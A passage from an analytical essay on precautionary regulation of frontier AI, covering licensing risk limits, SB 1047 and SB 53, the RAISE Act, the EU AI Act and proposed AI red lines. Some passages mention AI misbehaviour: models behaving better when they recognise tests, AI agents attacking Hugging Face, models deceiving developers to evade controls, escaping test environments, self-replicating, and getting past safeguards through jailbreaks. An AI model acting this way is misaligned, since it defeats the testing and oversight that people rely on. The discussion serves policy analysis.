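Testing alone could support a limit of 1 in 100,000 if 300,000 trials produced no failure. A developer can run that many automated tests quite cheaply, but the trials have to resemble the situations the model will meet, including attempts by clever people to misuse it, and no one can run a trial of a real catastrophe. The model must also not behave better because it recognises a test, and Wasil and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that models sometimes do recognise tests.

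Developers could combine several safeguards, as aviation does, such as a filter on requests, a monitor that watches the model and an alarm that stops it. If each missed 1 attack in 100 and their failures were independent, all three would miss the same attack only 1 time in a million. But the safeguards may share weaknesses, especially if a company builds them from similar models. If every attack that gets past the first also gets past the others, the combined miss rate is still 1 in 100.

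The simplest argument for safety is that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. This holds for most commercial AI, and it used to hold for the largest models too. It is ceasing to hold for frontier models, as Anthropic found for chemical and biological weapons risks and OpenAI found for hacking risks.

Other methods were not ready when Wasil and colleagues reviewed them in 2024. They found no case in which research on models' internals could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety, and few formal guarantees for frontier systems. Miotti wrote that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". He concluded that companies may have to find new methods before regulators let them continue.

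A licence that capped the risk of loss of control near 1 in 100,000 would probably amount to a ban on frontier models. If the danger is real, this is not an objection to the rule, because strong precaution is partly for cases where nobody can show that a system is safe. But a legislator who votes for such a licence should expect it to stop frontier training, possibly for many years, and shouldn't present it as a routine check. Unlike an outright ban, a licence still lets developers of weaker models go ahead.

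A looser limit might be achievable, but there is no agreed way to tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk. Regulators would have to rely on judgement, under pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake. They might accept procedures in place of safety, and the licence would then resemble the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

### A duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law requires states to regulate frontier AI. The precautionary principle has spread from environmental treaties to public health and biotechnology, and they conclude from this that it is now a general principle of international law. In their view, scientific disagreement about whether AI could cause human extinction does not excuse inaction, because many leading researchers consider it a serious threat.

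A stronger form of precaution imposes a duty to act, which goes further than saying that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2011 opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which connected precaution with states' duty of due diligence. Under that opinion, a state has to act where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also ground the duty in the right to life, which can require governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

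A duty to regulate could mean anything from reporting rules to a ban. Druzin and colleagues favour a reversed burden of proof, under which states would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the potential harms. Their reason comes from Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented in 1995 when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests. He argued that the party creating a danger should have to produce the evidence, because it often holds most of the information. AI developers likewise know far more about their models than a regulator does.

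This argument is convincing for records that companies already have, such as test results and security failures. It is weaker where the developers don't understand their models either. A company can't hand over knowledge it lacks, though it may still be sensible to make it responsible for the research, because it has the models, the staff and the money. The proposed standard is also extremely high. People don't "fully understand" the effects of many medicines they take. And because the rule concerns the market, it might not stop a developer from training a dangerous model or using it internally.

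There is little legal support for reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues admit that this reading "has not yet received sufficient international support". In 2010 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden under the treaty at issue. Even the broader claim that precaution binds all states is open to dispute. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law.

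On a weaker reading, the principle permits countries to regulate but doesn't require them to. That still has practical value because trade law limits how far a country can restrict foreign products. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a qualified minority of scientists. A country that refused to admit unlicensed AI models could make a similar argument about minority expert opinion. This weaker reading has much better support in the case law, and it fits weak precaution more closely than strong.

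### Does licensing protect the companies that ask for it?

The most common political objection to licensing is regulatory capture, in which a rule or agency ends up serving the industry it should control. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made this charge against Amodei's November plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the plan's reception outside Anthropic as "chilly".

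The economic argument is sound but limited. If an application costs $20 million, it takes up a fifth of the budget of a start-up planning a $100 million training run, but only 0.2 percent of the budget of a company spending $10 billion. The start-up may give up, and the large company then has one less competitor. Large companies can also influence the details of the rules. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

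One reply is to license only the largest models. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 56 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip at 50 percent utilisation, and would cost about $110 million at $2 an hour. Few start-ups train models of that size. The reply gets weaker as computing gets cheaper, and it doesn't help a well-funded newcomer trying to catch the leaders.

Another reply is that companies shouldn't write the rules. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Many of these groups criticize the industry, so the companies' interests alone can't explain the demand for strict rules. But the government would still need technical advice to write the standards, and much of the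 expertise is inside the companies.

Sacks's charge also concerns motive, but a company can want a good rule for selfish reasons. Airlines benefit from strict safety rules because passengers trust them, and the rules still save lives. A licence that keeps competitors out without making anyone safer would support the charge, and a licence that rewards paperwork fits that description better than one with a demanding safety standard. But a demanding standard can also protect established companies if no new model can pass and existing models stay on sale, because newcomers then can't replace them. Regulators could avoid this by applying the standard to existing models too.

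Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had to show that the plane was safe, but it also helped judge the evidence. AI regulators would face the same temptation to rely on the companies they oversee. The FRONTIER Act responds to this risk by requiring yearly reports on whether the outside organisations that verify developers' compliance are independent of the AI industry.

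The objection therefore applies more to how governments design licences than to the idea that developers should have to show their models are safe. It is a good reason to keep the threshold high, publish the standard and pay the evaluators from public funds, but it doesn't show that an unlicensed model is safe.

### The test case

In the test case, reviewers' estimates of the chance of losing control of a planned model ranged from 0.1 to 10 percent. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the developer could get a licence by running the required safety programmes. Under the senators' 2025 bill, it could start training immediately and release the model after taking part in the tests, even if the testers put the risk at 10 percent.

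Under the sample limit of 1 in 100,000, a regulator would have to refuse permission, because even the lowest estimate is 100 times the limit. Aguirre's guarantee would also rule out the training run. Under the market rule that Druzin and colleagues favour, the developer couldn't sell the model until people fully understood its effects, but could still train it and might lose control of it before the rule applied.

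## Numbers that trigger duties: compute and harm thresholds in AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that use numerical thresholds to trigger duties. Some thresholds, such as training compute or company revenue, determine whom a law covers. Others, measured in deaths or dollars, determine which risks a developer has to consider. None of the laws requires an authority to judge a model safe before its developer trains or releases it.

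A compute threshold brings a model under the law without any evidence of danger, even if every test suggests that the model is harmless. The developer can usually work out before training starts whether a model will cross it. This makes the threshold precautionary in form, but the duties attached to it may be light. In California, a company that trains a model above the threshold but earns $500 million a year or less has to report serious incidents and publish a few facts at release, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

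Harm thresholds also apply before anyone has been hurt, but they usually require some sign of danger. California's law covers only a "foreseeable and material risk", which excludes purely speculative risks.

### The figures

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, set the pattern. It passed in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it a month later. Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted a milder law, SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

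New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025 and replaced nearly all of it the next spring with *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Scope | Harm that counts | Safety duty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Court orders; up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent |
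| RAISE Act as first passed | The same, plus some smaller copies; developers that have spent over $100 million on compute | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Appropriate safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Court orders; up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
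| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a filing with the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, from January 2027 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Models above 10^25 operations, by presumption, and others by designation | No number | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Limits on sale; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

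SB 1047 doesn't define "mass casualties". The later state laws give a number, but the deaths or damage must come from a single incident. Suppose a model acting without supervision defrauds 20,000 people of $100,000 each. The losses total $2 billion, but if a court treats each fraud as a separate incident, the risk isn't legally catastrophic, however foreseeable it was.

California and New York both broadened the risks covered by their AI bills while reducing what they required of developers. In July 2025, California's SB 53 still had a threshold of 100 casualties and would have required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law lowers the threshold to 50 but doesn't require audits. New York also lowered its threshold from 100 to 50, in the same amendment that removed its ban on releasing dangerous models.

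The revenue threshold measures whether a company can afford to comply, not how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors could train an extremely powerful model before selling anything, and it would escape most of SB 53's duties. The original RAISE Act would have covered that company because it counted spending on compute.

### From assurance to care

Early drafts of SB 1047 exempted a developer from most of its duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties. On June 5, 2024, the California Legislature replaced this phrase with "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer without an exemption needed a safety protocol that gave reasonable assurance either that its models would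 have no hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent unreasonable risk. It also could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

This was strong precaution, since training could not start until the developer had a good enough case for safety. But the developer judged that case itself. It had to certify its compliance to a new state office under penalty of perjury but didn't need the office's approval.

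The exemption was removed after an Assembly committee proposed eliminating it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*). In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a supporter of the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and developers can't foresee every harm. Reasonable care means doing what a reasonable person would have done in the developer's situation, and it is the most common standard in American law on accidental harm.

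A developer can take reasonable care without being able to give reasonable assurance, because care is about the developer's conduct and assurance is about the model. For example, a company might follow the best known practices, run every available test and still be unable to tell whether its model could help someone design a pathogen.

Both versions would have required the attorney general to sue and show a violation, but the change also affected what that involved. The June version would have required showing only that the assurance was missing, while under the August version the attorney general would have had to show that a careful developer would have acted differently.

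American judges sometimes decide what care requires by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. If a filter would eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is $1 million. A developer would then be careless to leave out the filter if it cost $500,000, but not if it cost $5 million. The calculation is much the same as in the Asilomar principles, but here a judge can check it.

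Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, wrote of the final version that "No one ever has to 'prove' anything." Developers would indeed not have had to prove safety, but they would have had to produce a lot of evidence. They would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and a senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement assessing the remaining risk. In legal terms, the final bill put much of the burden of producing evidence on developers and left the burden of persuading a court with the state.

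The bill was stricter about release. It barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Read literally, this applied even to a developer that had taken every precaution. But the state would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, and could collect civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Before that, it could ask a judge to stop the release. Calvin described the standard for persuading a judge as high, but one the state could meet "when truly necessary".

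The final text of SB 1047 dropped the explicit bar on starting a risky training run, but still required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a dangerous model. Over the summer, the bill had moved from the strong form of precaution to the middle one.

### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, California governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected to basing the law on a model's cost and computing power rather than on its "actual risks". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

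The danger from small models is a reason to extend a law to them, and it doesn't justify leaving large models unregulated. The complaint about basic functions is fairer, because most uses of a large model are harmless. But the bill targeted harms that could come from any copy of the model, including one used by a terrorist. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a company has developed a system unsafely, nobody can enforce rules on how people use it.

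Newsom also wanted more evidence. He wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had just signed. That sounds like a preference for prevention over precaution. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is a weak precautionary claim. His position was probably between the two, favoring action before a disaster but only after an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. He didn't specify what that analysis would have to show. The bill's own testing and record-keeping duties would have supplied some of the evidence he wanted.

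### Disclosure instead of approval

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The law sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A company could write in its framework that it will release any model with less than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, then release one with a 4 percent chance and still comply.

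The law does make a company's own promises enforceable. If a company's framework rules out releasing models with some dangerous ability, releasing one anyway could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Since the state can penalise a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a lax one, cautious companies take on more legal risk than companies that promise little.

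New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, went further and provided that a large developer "shall not deploy" a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this ban under "Strict Liability", meaning liability that doesn't depend on carelessness. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the New York version because it offered recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

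Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the legislature had agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". "Unreasonable risk" is vague, though courts have long applied similar words to cars and machinery. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The replacement has no ban on deployment and no provision for court orders to stop a model.

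To enforce the original ban, New York would have had to prove that a model was too dangerous to release. Now it only has to prove that a company failed to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework. That is much easier to prove, but it means that neither the developer nor the state has to show whether the model is safe.

Under one clause of the amended act, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. This resembles licensing, but the statement mostly lists names, addresses and owners, and the act gives the office no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The requirement is therefore closer to registration than to the approval of a medicine. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than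 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in this group.

Illinois added independent audits, a requirement with no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, auditors will check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

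The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which requires companies to disclose their risks and lets investors decide whether to buy. Disclosure is a weaker precaution for AI, because an investor who ignores a warning loses his own money, while an AI catastrophe would hurt many people who never chose to use the model.

### Reporting an escape

Incident reports matter for precaution because they can reveal a danger before it causes serious harm. California narrowed several categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

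Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so the rule on loss of control would not have required a report. Another rule covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the agents' behaviour met that description. The original RAISE Act would have fitted the incident better, because it covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if that behaviour was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

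*The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would count any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, interprets this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment.

### The European presumption

The EU uses compute as evidence of capability. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" (RGPD, *Article 51*). The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. At the prices used earlier for a 10^26 run, training with 10^25 operations costs about $11 million.

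A developer can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, but only on whether the extra duties apply. If it fails to persuade the European Commission, it can still sell the model as long as it evaluates the model, reduces systemic risks, protects the model against theft and reports serious incidents.

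The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now also intervene afterwards, by evaluating these models itself and restricting their access to the market. This gives the EU a stronger remedy than any of the three states has, even leaving aside its separate list of prohibited AI uses. But a model stays on the market until the Commission acts against it.

### Small but dangerous models

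Newsom's point about small models has become stronger since 2024. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If Kaplan counts operations as the state laws do, those models are not "frontier models" in California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks anyway, but the laws might not require a less careful company with an equally capable model to do so.

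Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the European threshold.

Suppose a start-up spends about $5.5 million training a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, and the model can give expert help with a biological weapon. A large company trains an equally dangerous model with ten times as much compute.

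| Law | Start-up's model | Large company's model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Escapes | Escapes, unless it is a modified version of a larger model |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Escapes | Escapes, unless distilled from a larger model |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Escapes | Escapes |
| EU AI Act | Escapes, unless its capabilities come to the Commission's attention | Covered by presumption |

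Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it acquires similar abilities. New York's original law covered distilled models only if the computing cost more than $5 million and the developer had also spent over $100 million on training frontier models. It would therefore have applied to a large company's distilled model, but not to one from a start-up that had spent less than $100 million.

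In Europe, a large model comes under the rules without any evidence of danger. The Commission can also designate a small one, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but this happens only after someone has noticed what the model can do. The criteria for designation in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data.

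Californian legislators knew about the problem. Before June 2024, SB 1047 also covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The clause would have continued to cover models that capable as better algorithms reduced the compute they needed. The June amendments deleted it and added the condition that training must cost more than $100 million, which could exempt a training run of a given size as compute gets cheaper. If the price of an hour on an H100 chip fell from $2 to $1.50, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $84 million instead of $110 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the $100 million.

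California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation might then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year but can't make them itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the law for being hard to update.

There are still good reasons to keep a compute threshold. SB 53 lists some of them as criteria for future definitions: a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law applies, and outsiders should be able to check. A capability test meets both criteria poorly, because developers usually run it themselves on a finished model. A lower compute threshold would cover more dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones. Covering harmless models matters more if the law stops them, which is expensive,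 than if it only requires developers to publish a safety framework, which costs little. Laws that only require disclosure could therefore use a much lower threshold than 10^26, but the states combined light duties with a high threshold.

### Washington's voluntary accord

Congress has not passed a comparable law, though the Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The White House has relied on voluntary commitments that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made in an accord on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. The accord applies only to the companies that signed it, so it doesn't need a compute threshold to define who is covered, and a small model from one of the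 six might receive more scrutiny under it than under SB 53.

### The test case

In the test case, a developer plans a model stronger than any yet released, and reviewers put the chance of losing control of it at 0.1 to 10 percent. Under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315, training could start immediately. A large enough company whose run used more than 10^26 operations would have to follow its published framework and summarise its risk assessments at release. The reviewers' estimates could stop the run only if the company's own framework required it. These duties might not apply to a model trained below the compute threshold, as most Claude models of 2026 were.

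The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would probably have prevented the run, because inconclusive tests and estimates as high as 10 percent hardly amount to reasonable assurance. Under the final version, the developer could have started training once it had a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. California could later have asked a court to block the release, and might have won even if the judge accepted the lowest estimate, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of mass casualties is arguably unreasonable.

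Training the model would almost certainly take more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the developer would have to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of it. The Commission could keep the model off the market if it found those efforts inadequate, but the developer would not need the Commission's permission for the training run.

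## Prohibitions meant to hold whatever the benefits: AI red lines

A red line prohibits a use or behaviour of AI regardless of the benefits, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids nerve gas even when using it could shorten a war. California's law, by contrast, lets a company whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations carry on once it has published a safety framework.

In September 2025 two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. Their FAQ defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

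Under strong precaution, a developer can go ahead if it has good enough evidence of safety, but a red line applies whatever the evidence in a particular case. The authorities don't have to prove that the case is dangerous, and the developer has no burden of proof, because no demonstration of safety would be enough. A red line also has no exit condition, although governments can repeal it.

Within its scope, a red line is stricter than a licence, but it usually covers far fewer activities. A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would not affect most companies' plans. Some red lines are preventive rather than precautionary. A ban on AI-generated images of child abuse, for example, addresses an established harm.

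### Why stop weighing benefits?

Governments consider benefits when they decide where to draw a red line, but officials ignore benefits when they apply it. This can be sensible if the people who would otherwise judge each case make mistakes.

Suppose an agency receives 100 requests a year to use AI for something risky. Ten of the uses would be worth $50 million each, and the other 90 would be disastrous. The agency approves all the good ones and, by mistake, 2 percent of the bad ones, or 1.8 a year on average. If each mistake costs $1 billion, judging case by case gains $500 million and loses $1.8 billion, so a flat ban is better. If each mistake costs $100 million, it loses only $180 million, and the ban is worse. Red lines therefore make most sense where a single mistake would be enormous or irreversible.

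A rule without exceptions also resists gradual erosion, because once an agency grants one exception, the next applicant can cite it and ask for a slightly larger one. The organisers of the Global Call mention a case from early 2026, in which Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War and would not drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. But a company's own limits only restrict what customers can get from that company, which is one reason to want an international rule.

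Clear prohibitions are also easier to verify, because it is simpler for an inspector to find out whether a weapon exists than to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which set up a verification body, states have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But a clear prohibition still needs inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the organisers also cite as a success, is just as clear but has no inspections, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing it.

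The organisers' main political argument is that red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders, and if a rule has no exceptions, neither side has to trust the other's judgement about when one is justified. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That agreement was probably easy to reach, since neither country seems to have wanted AI to control its arsenal. Rivals will find it much harder to give up something that both expect to be useful, such as automated AI research.

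Refusing exceptions can do harm in rare cases. For example, a warship's computer may be able to shoot down attackers faster than the crew can react. A ban on weapons that kill people without human control would still let the computer destroy a missile, which has nobody aboard. But if the attacker is a piloted aircraft, the ship's crew may die because they obeyed the ban. Drafters can add an exception for self-defence, but then the agency again has to decide case by case whether it applies.

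Treaties are also slow to change, so a red line drawn for the models of 2025 may be in the wrong place by 2027. Many red lines have unclear boundaries. A city that uses AI to count pedestrians isn't conducting mass surveillance, and one that tracks every resident by face is, but many real systems fall somewhere in between.

### What the Global Call asks for

The Global Call urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but its text doesn't contain any red lines. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

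The signatories say that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively or harmfully, and that many experts warn human control will become harder to maintain. The signatories want governments to act before anyone has proved that a disaster is coming, so the standard of evidence for action is fairly low. The harm threshold is "universally unacceptable risks", which depends on agreement as well as severity. On a strict reading, a risk that one powerful government is willing to accept would not qualify, however severe it was.

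The Call doesn't use the word "extinction" because its organisers concluded, after some hesitation, that most of the heads of state and organisations they wanted would then have refused to sign. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, because that would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and because early feedback suggested that policymakers would find it more concrete. A government can therefore support the Call without estimating the chance of extinction. The disadvantage is that the Call lists an engineered pandemic and mass unemployment together without ranking the pandemic higher.

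The FAQ gives examples of possible red lines, though the organisers don't endorse any of them and leave the exact definitions to scientists and diplomats. Most of the examples contain a qualifier.

| Example | Limiting words | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear weapons | Launch authority and "critical" command decisions | Less important support tasks |
| Weapons that kill people | "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability" | AI weapons with both |
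| Social scoring and mass surveillance | None, apart from "mass" | Narrower surveillance |
| Posing as a human | "without disclosing their AI nature" | A human-like chatbot with a notice |
| Child sexual abuse material | None | Nothing |
| Contact with children | "hidden or manipulative" | Open contact, after an impact assessment |
| Mass persuasion | Abilities that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels", used to manipulate large populations | Persuasion at or below expert level |
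| Agents for cyberattacks | "uncontrolled release" | Building them and releasing them under controls |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Applies to deployment | Development |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | "without explicit human authorization" | Both, if a human authorises them |
| Systems nobody can switch off | Not "immediately terminated" if control is lost | Any system with a working off switch |

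A rule can have a qualifier and still be absolute. "Nobody may drive without a licence" has no exceptions, but it sets a condition on driving rather than banning it. One way to tell a ban from a condition is to ask whether someone who wants to do the thing can take a step that makes it legal. A company that wants its chatbot to sound human can add a notice, but a government that wants to give its citizens social scores has no such option. By this test, the examples on nuclear launch, social scoring and mass surveillance, child abuse material and weapons of mass destruction are true bans, at least for deployment. The other seven are mostly conditions on how people build or use AI.

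Some of the conditions are still demanding. The shutdown example forbids developing a system unless people will be able to shut it down. This is stricter than the 2018 termination obligation that inspired it, which required an institution to shut a system down after losing control of it.

Other red lines demand very little. The one on self-improvement applies only when there is no "explicit human authorization", so an executive could tell a model to spend a year designing its own successors. A manager could also meet the condition by approving every change the model suggests without understanding any of them. When a reader asked why superintelligence wasn't among the examples, an organiser answered that this red line covers its precursors. But it covers them only if they improve themselves without permission, and the companies most likely to attempt this would presumably give that permission.

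The persuasion example applies only to abilities that "demonstrably" exceed expert level, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to enforce the ban. The cyberattack example includes finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them, so an illegal agent could become legal if defenders got faster.

The organisers also present the companies' safety frameworks as examples of red lines already in use. They quote OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of models with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. That promise is a conditional pause, because OpenAI can end it by improving its safeguards, whereas a red line as the FAQ defines it would stay in place.

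### Forbidding a machine to misbehave

The FAQ separates red lines on uses of AI from red lines on AI behaviours. Rules about uses apply to people. A police force can obey a law against mass surveillance even if its software makes such surveillance possible, and a court can punish the officers responsible if they break the law.

A red line on an AI system's behaviour prohibits something the system may do even if nobody involved wants it to. A model can't be fined, and a developer can't prevent unwanted behaviour just by deciding against it. Lawmakers can only require developers to design systems that won't behave that way and to test them before release.

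*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, uses surveillance to show how red lines on AI use differ from red lines on AI behaviour. A red line on use forbids people to watch public spaces with AI, while one on behaviour requires an AI agent to refuse to track its owner's neighbours, even when the owner asks for this as a security measure. The refusal also has to withstand jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

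A red line on behaviour therefore needs a second rule for establishing that a system will comply. The post would require developers to show with high confidence, before deployment, that their systems will not cross the line. This second rule is strong precaution. The behaviour stays forbidden whatever the evidence, but the system can go on sale once its developer has made the case. The Global Call's organisers expect something similar, since they want national regulators to license and audit advanced systems.

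Testers first need a definition of the behaviour they are testing for. The post suggests marking one boundary below which a behaviour is clearly acceptable and another above which it clearly isn't, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. It tries this with "power-seeking", which it defines as taking an action that gives the system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". But an agent that requests a faster computer to finish its assigned work might meet that definition.

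Self-replication is easier to define, because copying is an identifiable event, but a careless definition would still include ordinary software. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, solve problems by copying and varying candidate solutions, and nobody considers them dangerous. A definition could exclude them by covering only systems that copy themselves to other computers.

The post concludes that even with a good definition, developers of current language models "probably" can't prove compliance, because they can't trace why a model produces a particular output. If they could, they might well find that the model would cross the line, because developers train these models to imitate people, who deceive one another and try to preserve themselves.

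Testing gives only limited assurance that a model won't cross a red line. If a model passes 1 million random tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in a million. At that rate, a model handling a billion requests a day would cross the line about 3,000 times. Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random, and one who finds a prompt that works can publish it.

A regulator could accept a very low failure rate instead of demanding perfection, but the rule would then be a numerical safety standard like those Wasil and colleagues proposed for licensing. Or it could forbid the capability itself, since a model that can't design a pathogen won't do so whatever the prompt. But many useful systems have dangerous capabilities. For example, an agent that is good at installing software on servers can probably also install a copy of itself.

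### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing that March, lists five red lines, all of them on behaviour:

- No system should be able to copy itself, upgrade itself or create new systems of similar or greater ability "without explicit human approval and assistance".
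- No system should "unduly" increase its own power and influence.
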